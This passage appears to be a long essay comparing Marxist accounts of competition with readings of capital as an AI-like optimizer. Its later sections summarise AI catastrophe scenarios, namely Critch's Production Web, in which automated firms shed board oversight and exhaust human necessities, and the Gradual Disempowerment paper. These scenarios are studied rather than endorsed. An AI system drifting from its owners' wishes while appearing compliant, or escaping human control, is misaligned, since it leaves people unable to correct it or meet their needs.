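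A defender of Brenner can answer that these responses do not all work equally well for long. Once some tenants improve their land, rents rise for everyone, and working longer hours or borrowing again will not cover the increase. A particular tenant's choice remains uncertain, but fewer responses will keep tenants on the land. This answer resembles Alchian's argument about firms and has the same weakness, because it depends on how quickly the less successful responses fail.

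The criticism started a long debate. *Two historicisms*, which supports Knafo and Teschke with reservations, accepts a real divide between structural and historical explanation, but finds their version of it misleading and prefers to treat it as a continuum. This is a sensible correction, since no historian can describe what people did under pressure without some idea of the pressure. Knafo and Teschke (2021) replied to their critics in *The antinomies of political Marxism* and kept their historicist position.

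### Chibber on why culture follows structure

The American sociologist Vivek Chibber defends structural explanation in *The Class Matrix* (2022) against theorists who argue that culture comes first because a social structure can affect people only through the meanings they give it. Chibber accepts their premise about meaning. A congregation, for example, exists only if its members have learned to see one man as their priest and still believe in his authority. Owners and workers also have to learn their roles.

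Chibber then argues that the penalties are different. A worker who dislikes wage labour still needs to eat, and an owner who has not learned to watch his costs will lose his firm to someone who has. Workers and owners therefore have strong reasons to acquire the beliefs and habits their positions require. He concludes that, in most cases, culture adjusts to the class structure.

Chibber uses the same reasoning to explain why workers put up with capitalism. He thinks they are mostly resigned to it, whereas many Marxists have said that ideology wins their consent. A worker who joins a strike risks his job, and if the strike succeeds he would get the higher wage without having joined. Trying on his own to keep his job or find a better one is usually safer, even if he sees clearly that his employer gains at his expense. Workers can overcome this by building a culture of solidarity, but nothing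 in their position guarantees that they will. Chibber thus thinks that class positions predict how people typically act, but he denies that this makes people puppets or any political outcome certain.

Chibber's argument depends on how strong the penalties are. A worker without savings feels them within weeks, so his claim that people from very different cultures take jobs when they have no other income is convincing. Owners may not feel them for years, and the lower wages under managers with business degrees suggest that beliefs learned outside the firm matter where competition leaves room for them. Culture should therefore matter more among the owners and managers of a profitable company than among its employees. Chibber's reasoning can accommodate this if he gives up the idea that both classes are equally constrained.

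### Mau on competition and class domination

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau connects competition with class in *Mute Compulsion* (2023). He takes his title from Marx's remark that once capitalism is established, the silent compulsion of economic relations usually keeps workers under the capitalist's control without direct force. Most theories of power concentrate on violence, which acts on people's bodies, and ideology, which acts on their beliefs. Economic power instead arranges the material conditions in which people have to live. Mau argues that this power is possible because human beings depend on tools that are separate from their bodies and that other people can therefore own.

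He distinguishes two kinds of relation. Vertical relations hold between those who control the means of production and those who have to work for them. Horizontal relations hold among firms, and among workers looking for jobs. Two imaginary economies show that vertical relations and competition among firms can each exist without the other. If every firm merged into one, competition among capitals would end, but workers would still own nothing and would have to accept the terms of the only employer. If every firm were a workers' co-operative, like the factories Marx discussed, there would be no capitalist class, but competition would remain.

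Mau argues that the two kinds of relation support each other in capitalism. Producers compete as they do because they have lost independent access to what they need, and this loss also creates the class of wage workers. Employers then pass the pressure of competition on to their workers. An owner facing a cheaper rival speeds up the work or holds down pay, and his workers have little power to refuse because others are competing for their jobs. Competition compels the owner too, but it compels him to exploit other people. Mau therefore disagrees both with Marxists who see only the rule of one class over another and with the historian Moishe Postone, who sees domination in capitalism as fundamentally impersonal.

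Mau's distinction between the horizontal pressure among owners and workers' need for a wage improves on the claim that everyone is a victim of the system. An owner who loses to his competitors usually has to look for a job, as his employees already had to. The distinction also explains why pressure between owners falls so heavily on people who own nothing, which Marx's chapters on competition leave unclear. But Mau describes a form of power without estimating its strength. Some badly managed firms survive for decades, which is evidence that the horizontal pressure varies a great deal from trade to trade, while workers' need for a wage varies much less.

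In *Valuing Transition/Transitioning Value*, Dönmez, Pal and Sutton (2025) address the relation between class struggle and impersonal pressure by trying to combine Political Marxism with Open Marxism, a school that treats categories such as value and the state as forms of class struggle. Critics say Open Marxists have no proper account of how capitalism began and end up making class struggle secondary to value. Dönmez, Pal and Sutton think these criticisms leave the school open to the charge that it tacitly relies on the old account in which capitalism grows out of trade. Mau is less exposed to this charge because he builds on Brenner's work, though he is more concerned with how capital keeps its power than with how it first acquired it.

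## Readings of capital as a system that pursues its own growth

Heinrich and Mau both hold that capitalists wield capital's power over workers. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* explains that capitalists do so only as personifications of capital. Other writers treat capital itself as the agent, a system that pursues its own growth and uses both owners and workers. The Marxists among them usually start from chapter 4 of the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx calls value an automatic subject.

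### The automatic subject

In Marx's example, a merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes that value keeps changing between money and commodities without being lost, and so becomes an *automatisches Subjekt* ("automatic subject"). The 1887 English translation says only that value "assumes an automatically active character", which leaves out the philosophical term "subject". Later translators restored it. Micaloni (2024) notes in *Automatic subject* that critical writers now widely take the analogy between capital and a subject for granted.

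A subject in this sense acts, and stays the same through its own changes. Value seems to meet the second condition. If the merchant dies while his money is tied up in cotton, his heir can sell the cotton for £110, and a bookkeeper can follow the capital through the whole sequence despite the change of owner. Marx says that the money starts from the merchant's person and returns to it, then corrects "person" to "pocket". But value cannot buy or sell cotton without people, and Marx's readers disagree about whether he forgot this or was describing how things look when one ignores it.

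One sentence favours a literal reading, since Marx says that "in truth" value is the active factor in the process, but most of the surrounding language counts against it. He writes that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself and that it lays golden eggs, and he compares the £100 and its £10 increment to God the Father and God the Son. He also credits the description of capital as money that begets money to the mercantilists, the early economists who first interpreted capital. The chapter ends by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears "prima facie within the sphere of circulation". In the next few chapters Marx turns from the market to production and traces the increment to unpaid labour, so money seems to grow by itself only to someone who looks at purchases and sales and ignores the work.

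Marx thought the appearance had some basis in reality, however. In chapter 15 he discusses two descriptions of the factory by the Scottish writer Andrew Ure. In one, skilled workers tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton, and the workers are organs subordinate to its moving force. Marx comments that the first description fits any large-scale use of machinery, and that the second, in which the automaton is the subject, fits capital's use of machinery. Similarly, he seems to have thought that the growth of value really does govern what people do when they produce for profit, although value has no mind or powers of its own, and that this would end if they organised production differently.

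### Postone's blind subject

According to Jackson, the historian Moishe Postone's *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) makes capital the subject of its own process and the main subject of Marx's book. The model for this subject is Hegel's *Geist*, or world spirit. Postone's *Lukács and the Dialectical Critique of Capitalism* (2003) describes Geist as creating the world by turning itself into objects and institutions, and forming itself in doing so. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács had given this role to the working class, which makes the social world without yet recognising it as its own work. Postone gives the role to capital, which, unlike Hegel's spirit, is blind and belongs to only one period of history.

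Postone's reading of capital as the historical subject changes what it would mean to end capitalism. He says that "traditional Marxism" defines capitalism by private property and the market, and so expects socialism to keep industrial labour much as it is, under collective ownership and a plan. Around 1900, sociologists such as Max Weber and Émile Durkheim had objected that abolishing the market and private property would preserve or even strengthen the worst features of modern society. Postone agrees with them about the problem but attributes those features to capital. In his view, workers who took over the factories but kept working in the same way for the same ends would still be serving capital. In a passage that Autonomies (2018) reproduces, he writes that people could become the subjects of their own practices for the first time only by overcoming this historical subject.

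Postone describes the pressure as a treadmill, which Marx's example in chapter 12 illustrates. Once every firm has switched to the new method, workers make twice as many articles in twelve hours but add no more value than before. Each firm has to reach the new standard just to earn what it earned before, and then a firm raises the standard again.

This describes impersonal pressure well, but the treadmill effect occurs only because rivals copy one another. In Mau's imaginary economy with only one firm, nothing would compel the managers to look for faster methods. Postone can reply that they would still measure wealth in labour time, but measuring wealth this way would not force them to increase it. His version of capital as a subject therefore seems to depend on competition, which he treats as secondary.

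Other Marxists object to Postone's treatment of workers. *Death of the Death of the Subject* disputes, from a Marxist-humanist position, what it identifies as his most distinctive claim, that the working class is an integral part of capitalism and not the embodiment of its negation. Jackson recalls the geographer David Harvey's remark that Marxists have never adequately reconciled the worker as an object for capital with the worker as a living, creative subject. Bidet, in *Miséria na filosofia marxista*, calls the scientific content of Postone's book insignificant and its politics disastrous. That is too harsh, since Postone can explain why Marx expected workers' co-operatives to reproduce the shortcomings of the system around them. But workers can be integral to capitalism and still change their conditions under it, as the mill workers who won the ten-hour law did.

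Heinrich more cautiously treats "automatic subject" as a paradox, because an automaton is lifeless while a subject directs what happens. In his reading, the system is lifeless and directs what happens only through the people who carry it out. If wages fall at a mill, this reading lets us identify who cut them and then ask what pressure that person was under. It also fits the evidence on managers better, since those with business degrees cut wages at firms where their predecessors had not. A theory in which managers merely transmit capital's commands cannot explain that difference.

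### Land and Alexander

Like Postone, the British philosopher Nick Land describes capital as a self-moving system, but he welcomes it. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) quotes his definition of capitalism as "the sovereign self-escalation of an innovative entity", whose essence is growth. In a 1988 essay, Land called production for profit a veneer over something more basic, a "positive-feedback detonation of production-for-production". Marx had used almost the same phrase, production for production's sake, in chapter 24 to sum up the mission that economists gave the capitalist class. Land also thinks that money gives an economy an intelligence of its own, because every sale puts a number on something before any economist has studied it.

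Land keeps Marx's endless movement of M–C–M′ and the idea that people are its instruments. He drops unpaid labour, class conflict and any hope that people might take control of what they have made. Without these, Marx's account of capitalism is no longer a criticism of it. Land's argument that capital is intelligent is also weak. Positive feedback means that a process produces more of what drives it, and a forest fire does this without being intelligent. Land also makes growth part of the definition of capitalism, so no slump could count as evidence against his theory.

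In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander starts from a similar picture and is horrified by it. Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, stands for industrial civilisation in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest die out or copy them. In the end everyone is worse off, with about the same relative position as before. His examples include arms races, cancer and an island where rats make music until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then have more surviving young, and after some generations no rat makes music.

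Capitalism is the fifth of Alexander's fourteen examples. He imagines an owner who would like to pay his garment workers more but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals. He adds that, from the little he knows of Marx, Marx understood this very well, and that people who reduce his argument to the greed of capitalists do him a disservice. Alexander keeps the idea that competition compels capitalists, but drops nearly everything that was meant to explain why this happens under capitalism in particular. His examples also include rats, which have no wages or profits. For Marx, competition does not always trap the competitors, since capitalists as a class can gain when cheaper goods lower wages. Alexander's wider category helps show what Marx's argument has in common with others, but it cannot explain why sixteenth-century English tenants had to compete in a way that French peasants did not.

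Alexander lists four things that slow the process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination. The owner of a coffee plantation cannot let the coffee become undrinkable or pay so little that nobody will pick it. But if a machine can pick it more cheaply, the owner no longer needs to care what the pickers want. Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. He hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition, whereas Marx looked to laws and workers' movements.

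The blog Nintil replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. This is plausible where restraint costs little. But in the version of Marx's example where a machine costs 6d a day to hire, a firm that declines to switch first gives up 60% of the profit it could have made, so 5% unselfishness would do little to hold it back.

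Alexander imagines the system as an agent, Moloch, without claiming that Moloch exists. He says that doing so shows how unlike an agent the system is, because an agent could stop doing what everybody hates. He rejects Land's enthusiasm because such a process has no wisdom to defer to, and because even a very intelligent system could have goals that nobody has reason to share.

### Corporations as slow AIs

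In December 2017 two science-fiction writers separately compared companies to the runaway machines that some technology billionaires had begun to fear. According to Boing Boing (2017), both suspected that these men were projecting what they knew of their own businesses onto computers.

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI with the single goal of making paperclips, which it pursues until it has used up the solar system's metal. Stross argued in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers in Leipzig, that similar machines already exist. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain passed an Act that let anyone register a company for a fee. In his account, a company may make cars or beer, but it also has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, and if it fails, a bigger company takes it over or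 it goes bankrupt. Its employees are as replaceable as the cells of a body, and it can dismiss even a chief executive who harms it.

Stross's account is close to Marx's view of personification, with the company in place of the capitalist. But it leaves out exploitation and wrongly names revenue as the company's goal. A firm that sold £10 notes for £9 could have high revenue, but it would lose money on every sale and eventually close. Marx's surplus value is a better candidate. To support his point about predation, Stross says that the lifespan of large American companies on the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. But when one company buys another, the capital usually continues under a new name. Marx called this centralisation, and would have seen it as the end of the firm but not of its capital.

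Stross also noticed that it is hard to say where the maximizer ends. He did not think the car industry could be one on its own. The system that keeps producing more traffic, and kills about 1.25 million people a year, also includes oil companies, road builders, insurers and the laws they lobby for. This larger system has no board of directors and no accounts that record its profit.

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that eventually covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that both the AI and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their course of action is a good idea. Corporate managers are presumably capable of insight, but he argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it and trains them to replace their own judgement with the market's. Chiang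 wants regulation, and he wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

Chiang keeps Marx's distinction between a person and his economic role, but drops the conclusion that the role usually determines what the person does. The 26 Staffordshire potteries that petitioned for a law against child labour already had the insight Chiang asks for, and said they could not act on it by agreement among themselves. His appeal has a better chance with Google, Facebook and Amazon, the companies he worries about most. He complains that they face too little competition, and a firm without serious rivals has room to reconsider what it does. If he is right, their conduct owes less to the coercive laws of competition than to what their owners and managers want.

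In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander agreed with Chiang that corporations and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers". People at Facebook know that friendships matter, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected only to Chiang's inference that fear of AI is mere projection. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but nobody thinks this proves them impossible. The objection is sound, but it leaves open whether "optimizer" accurately describes a company, let alone capital as a whole.

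### Carissimo and Korecki's model

The computational scientists Cesare Carissimo and Marcin Korecki tried to make the comparison exact using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its history is the record of its observations and actions so far, and its behaviour is a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next actions given any history.

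Carissimo and Korecki divide capital into small identical units, like pennies. Each unit "affords observations and actions", meaning that whoever controls it can see and do things that he otherwise could not. A pound invested in a Manchester mill lets its owner see the mill's order book and buy cotton for it. Some actions create new units, which is the model's version of surplus value. A capital agent is whoever controls a group of units, whether a person, a company or a state, and the more units it controls, the more it can do. Its goal is to maximise

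r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the new capital it gains now, r₁ what it gains in the next period, and so on. The discount factor γ measures the agent's patience, as it did for Blume and Easley's investors. Suppose one plan brings in £30 this year and nothing afterwards, and another brings in nothing this year and £40 next year. With γ at 0.9 the second plan is worth £36 and the agent chooses it. With γ at 0.5 it is worth only £20, and the agent takes the £30.

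In this model, agents choose their actions through two kinds of process, qualitative and quantitative. Qualitative processes draw on things that Carissimo and Korecki think numbers cannot capture, such as a person's ethics. Owen's decision to stop employing orphans would be an example. Quantitative processes work on numbers, and Carissimo and Korecki class them all as optimization. A program that chooses which videos to show people in order to sell more advertising is purely quantitative. They conclude that capital is artificially intelligent in proportion to how much quantitative processes drive it.

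Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that maximising capital is "ill-defined for an open system", because new actions keep becoming possible and some choices cannot be undone. A mill-owner in 1780 could not have compared his plans with ones that used machines not yet invented. The formula can also fail to rank plans because the sum is infinite. If gains grow by 5% a year and γ is 0.96, each term is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times the one before, so any two plans that grow this fast both have infinite totals. An agent can still try to accumulate, as they say, but the model then no longer defines the best way to do so.

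The model also assumes what Marx was trying to explain, because one of its ten propositions is that agents pursue accumulation. Nothing in the model drives an agent out of business for consuming its gains, so competition plays no part in setting that goal. Carissimo and Korecki present their propositions as a template that a real economy may or may not satisfy, and they leave checking the model against historical crises to later work.

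Following a quantitative rule is also different from pursuing growth. An owner who gives exactly a tenth of his profit to a school each year follows such a rule, but it slows his accumulation. The model's measure of order doesn't necessarily track growth either. Carissimo and Korecki calculate the entropy of capital, which is high when its units behave unpredictably, and say that agents lower it by coordinating the units they control. If two pounds each go into cotton or wool at random, there are four equally likely outcomes and the entropy is two bits. If one owner always invests them together, there are two equally likely outcomes and the entropy is one bit. If he hoards both pounds instead, there is only one possible outcome and the entropy is zero, but he earns nothing.

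### Does capital behave like an optimizer?

An optimizer steers outcomes towards higher values of some measure and corrects for disturbances. A chess program is a clear example, and a thermostat is a borderline one. To call capital an optimizer more than figuratively, one should be able to say what it maximizes and show that it does so by other means when one route is blocked. Comparing capital to a superintelligent AI also requires that capital have foresight.

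Individual firms fit the description of a system that pursues its own growth fairly well. They record profit in their accounts and many try to raise it, though the survival of badly managed firms shows that the effort can be half-hearted. The early Factory Acts provide good evidence that firms adjust when obstructed, since mill-owners responded to each new limit by finding another way to keep their machines running. Firms also plan ahead, borrowing against future income and building plants that will take years to pay for themselves.

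A measure that capital as a whole maximises is much harder to find. In Carissimo and Korecki's formula each agent counts only its own gains, and nothing ensures that pursuing them increases the total. By each pursuing its own profit, the two firms that hired machines at 6d a day halved their joint profit. A single owner of both firms would not have hired the machines. Rivals also spend money cancelling out one another's advertising. Each part's drive to grow therefore does not make growth the goal of the whole, which is consistent with Marx's view that capital can exist only as many capitals.

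Marx thought crises restored profitability by ruining some firms and letting others buy their machinery cheaply. Carissimo and Korecki describe crises as a partial death, and suggest that letting the system "die" might allow it to learn. But recovery alone is weak evidence of steering, because a pond also refills after a drought. In the slump of 1857–58, mills stood idle while people who could have worked in them needed wages. A system maximising total output or profit would have had good reason to restart the mills. Capital does move towards more profitable trades, which is a kind of correction, but the studies of profit rates suggest that it often moves slowly and incompletely.

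Capital as a whole least resembles an agent in its lack of foresight. An agent that owned all the English mills and cared about the next thirty years would have shortened the working day to avoid wearing out its workers, but it took Acts of Parliament to shorten it. Crediting capital with the legislators' foresight would mean including the state in the system. The workers who forced the Acts through would then have to be included too, and almost everything that happened in England would count as something capital intended.

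Defenders of the optimizer reading need not claim that capital has foresight. Alexander's standard example is evolution, which produced eyes and wings without looking ahead. Evolution is the better comparison, and Alchian had already applied it to firms, but it weakens the conclusion. At the rate inefficient American plants close, selection would take centuries to transform an industry. Owners and managers who are trying to make money do most of the steering in a capitalist economy, and the system has about as much intelligence as they and their computers put into it. "Capital seeks to expand" is a convenient summary of what they do under pressure from one another, but it is misleading when used to predict that capital will get around a crisis or a law in ways that no firm would find profitable.

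### When profit-seeking serves consumers

An economy does not necessarily have profit as its purpose, even if its firms pursue nothing else. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) asks whether an economy in which machines do all the work, including management, could still serve human beings. He uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who developed a mathematical method for planning production in 1939.

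Kantorovich's economy has a stock of natural resources and a list of processes that each turn certain quantities of some goods into certain quantities of others. A planner decides how fast to run each process. In McAllester's version, the planner aims to maximise the goods that reach consumers, weighted by the prices at which consumers will buy exactly what is on offer. Goods that only other processes use, such as engines that all go into cars, have no consumer price and do not add to this total themselves. The theorem says that the planner cannot improve the plan by small changes if and only if there are "shadow prices" for these internal goods at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

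Suppose 100 acres of land can grow bread by two automated methods. One yields three loaves an acre and the other two, and a loaf sells for £1. If the planner uses the better method everywhere, it breaks even at a shadow price of £3 an acre, and the other method would lose £1 an acre, so the plan passes the test. If he uses the worse method, it breaks even only at £2 an acre, and the better method would then make a profit of £1 an acre. That unclaimed profit shows that he is wasting land. Independent managers seeking profit would find the same improvement knowing only the prices and their own methods, so the planner could leave the decision to them.

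Profit in McAllester's theorem is a sign that something needs changing, and it disappears when nothing does. An economy that used all its machines to build more machines, and offered nothing to consumers, could score very well on accumulation under Carissimo and Korecki's formula but would score zero by McAllester's measure. Yet a manager who moves land from the worse method to the better one behaves the same way under both aims. Watching firms chase profits therefore cannot settle whether an economy exists for the sake of growth or of consumption, and one has to look at where the product goes.

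The result holds under demanding conditions, several of which McAllester states. Prices count people's wishes in proportion to their money. If a rich man will pay £5 for the beef an acre can provide for his dog, and a family can pay only £3 for the bread it can provide, the acre will be used for beef. McAllester sets this problem aside, noting that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The model is also static, and output rises in strict proportion to inputs. Passing the test shows only that no small change would improve a plan, so the plan may still be far from the best. In practice, the managers would have to adjust output step by step and keep measuring prices, and McAllester warns that this process might drift away from what consumers want.

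The set-up also assumes that nothing takes time, so it leaves out M–C–M′, in which a capitalist advances money and waits for it to return. Its processes can only turn goods into other goods. They cannot lobby for roads, as Stross's car companies did, or keep a better method off the market, and smoke that harms the neighbours counts only if someone puts a price on it. Carissimo and Korecki also doubt that prices only reflect preferences, because in a bubble a rising price makes people want a thing more.

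Full automation makes the question of income more pressing. In Marx's economy, employers have to pay workers, whose purchases give some firms a reason to produce what workers need. Nobody earns a wage in McAllester's economy, so a family that owned nothing and received no basic income would have no effect on any price. The managers could meet every condition of Kantorovich's theorem without producing any food for that family.

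## Marx's account and stories of AI catastrophe that no one chooses

An automated economy could leave people without food even if nobody meant it to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out after handing its work to AI, though no single person or machine is the cause. He calls the processes behind these stories robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs.

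Critch's everyday example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. It is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

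Thomas Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explains that in such cases roles like producer and consumer explain more of what happens than particular agents do. This is close to Marx's method of treating people as personifications of economic categories. But Gilbert's claim is weaker than the view that anyone in an owner's place would do the same. A RAAP can continue when one participant acts differently, as a group can keep walking when one walker wanders off, so an unusual owner like Robert Owen is no evidence against a RAAP in the cotton trade.

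### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, competing software companies sell "management assistants" that analyze a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all their work. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls the Production Web. One of these firms develops software that can also do engineering, and within a few years most firms in the web have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

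Goods become very cheap, so nobody can persuade a court that the firms are harming consumers. Regulators lose track of the firms' dealings once the firms use digital currencies. Eventually even board members cannot tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

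Critch then tells two more versions that change who does what, and both end in extinction like the first. In the second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries regulate more loosely to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind.

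The competition can also be military. In another of Critch's stories, two countries watch each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone, whether a computer launches the weapons or officers launch them on its advice.

Critch describes the competitive pressure to produce as a control loop, a mechanism that keeps bringing a system back on course. A thermostat restores a room's temperature whichever window someone opens. Similarly, he argues, competition keeps replacing slower methods of production with faster ones, whichever jobs go first. One could therefore predict that machines will displace people without knowing in what order jobs will be lost.

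Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way, so they illustrate robustness but are not evidence for it. Evidence has to come from real markets, where the control loop often seems weak. A commenter on the post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. Wide productivity gaps between factories support this objection. Critch partly allows for it when he says that researchers still need to establish how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry.

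Critch advises against treating a RAAP as an agent, which he thinks would confuse more than it helps, so he does not need to credit markets with intelligence as Nick Land does. He offers two explanations of the same disaster. The first is that many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. The natural remedy is then to give every agent a strong aversion to pushing people aside. The second is that competitive pressure gradually excluded human beings, in which case the remedy is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch considers the two explanations complementary, like chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body, and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary.

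Critch names Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of 2016 as one of the forerunners. It is a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops reflecting human values. A mine could sell ore to a robot-maker that sells its robots back to the mine, and both could grow without a human customer. Critch adds the idea that different actors can take the steps towards such an economy without changing the result.

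### Where Critch and Marx differ

| | Marx | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| **What compels firms** | Rivals with cheaper methods take their customers | Rivals that automate more work and negotiate faster |
| **Who is replaceable** | Any particular owner or worker, but not workers as a class | Managers, engineers, banks and eventually everyone |
| **Who gains** | Customers, innovators for a time, and employers if wages fall | Customers and owners at first, and finally no human being |
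| **What people lose** | Workers lose time and health, and small owners lose their capital | Control over production, and then their lives |
| **What remedy follows** | Laws that bind all employers, and eventually an end to production for profit | Less competitive pressure, more cooperation, and AI systems averse to harming people |

The process Marx describes depends on class, because owners pass the pressure of competition on to their workers. In Critch's story, humanity is more or less a single group. Workers who lose their jobs are well provided for, and the harm comes to everyone at the end. Marx would have asked who owned the automated firms, and why those owners would pay generously to dismiss workers they no longer needed.

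The difference affects the remedy. Gilbert thinks that disaster is most likely to come from particular market failures, and that governments may need new grounds for enforcing antitrust law against AI firms. Breaking up a dominant firm could make it easier to govern and would spread the gains among more owners. But it would also create more rivals, which could make the problem worse if competitive pressure drives automation.

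### Could capital exist without workers?

On Marx's theory, a fully automated Production Web could not make a profit, because all profit comes from unpaid labour. The corn economy used to explain Okishio's theorem gives a different answer. A farmer in that economy spends 0.6 corn on seed and 0.15 corn on wages, harvests 1 corn, and makes a 33% profit. If he replaces his workers with a robot that costs 0.15 corn to run, he still spends 0.75 corn to harvest 1. His surplus measured in labour time has vanished, but his harvest buys as much as before. If the robot costs only 0.1 corn, he can undercut every neighbour who still pays wages. Firms compete on costs, so automated firms could go on competing even if Marx was right about the source of value.

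Marx considered an economy with very little labour in a passage of the *Grundrisse* now known as the "Fragment on Machines". Workers there watch over the machinery, and wealth depends much more on the state of science than on hours worked. Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing labour time while still using labour time as the measure of wealth. He expected production for exchange to break down as a result, leaving people free to use the time that machines had saved. Automation ends capitalism in the Fragment, whereas in the Production Web firms go on competing after people have lost control. Marx does not explain why the owners of automated firms would stop trading, and the corn farmer seems to have no reason to.

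In 1905 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that capital accumulation could continue even if machines replaced every worker but one, who would run all the machines to make more machines. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff go further in *Inhuman Power* (2019), arguing that an AI with the full range of human abilities could replace labour power, so that capitalism might continue without human beings.

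Their argument has to account for the possibility that a firm could own such an AI. Marx's worker owns his labour power and sells it for a limited time. An AI that a firm buys resembles a loom or a horse, whose cost Marx counted as constant capital. AIs would resemble a working class only if they sold their own services. Whether or not they did, people who used to work for wages would lose the bargaining power they had when employers needed them. Employers in 1850 could not run their mills without the workers who were demanding shorter hours, but the owner of an automated mill could ignore such demands.

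### Would an automated firm stop serving its owners?

Critch writes that the firms in the Production Web roughly aim to maximise production. In the comments under his post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked why they would do so if their software was aligned with the firms' owners. An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what its users, or humanity as a whole, want. Christiano accepted that competition forces firms to produce efficiently and reinvest heavily, but argued that it does not determine what owners eventually do with the proceeds. If food ran short, an aligned chief executive would work as hard to secure food for the owners as it had to build factories.

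He also thought that looking after people would slow growth only a little. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of his income while others saved 99% would lose about half his share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. By the arithmetic used earlier for Ash and Birch, the loss is closer to a third, and the saver's wealth would still have grown almost 7,000-fold.

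Critch replied that boards would give up control step by step. At first an automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the chief executive to do without them, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. He regards alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

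Christiano answered that a system is misaligned in the standard sense if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. If he is right, better alignment research would prevent the disaster. Critch, however, wanted more researchers to work on how firms and countries could reach agreements. Both accepted that progress on either problem would make the story less likely to come true.

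Their disagreement depends largely on how much a firm gains by going without checks. Christiano assumes in his estimate that careful and careless investors earn the same return. But if a careless firm's early lead lets it earn a higher return, it can ruin the careful one, as Birch's smaller size ruined him. Critch did not estimate this advantage. When Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human welfare and also invested, Critch said that the second group would find it easiest to copy the first or invest in it. As Christiano pointed out, this assumes that the first group is already ahead.

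Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a handful of governments could stop such a race. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China accounted for about two fifths of the world economy. These governments already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch still saw a 10% or greater chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system over the same period at about 3% at most. A few governments should find it easier to agree than thousands of mill-owners did, but they have no parliament above them to enforce the agreement.

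### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to culture and the state. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms thus need people both to make their goods and to buy them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work more cheaply, this need disappears. People's deliberate controls weaken too, since people without jobs have no labour to withhold in a strike.

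Competition plays much the same role in this account as in Marx's. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Even the expectation of automation speeds it up, because people have less reason to learn skills that software will soon replace. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

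Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, automated firms outbid them for land and energy, much as an English tenant with a better crop rotation could outbid his neighbour, until people cannot afford necessities. A government could tax automated firms and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. States that live on oil money are already less responsive to their citizens for this reason. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing these outcomes.

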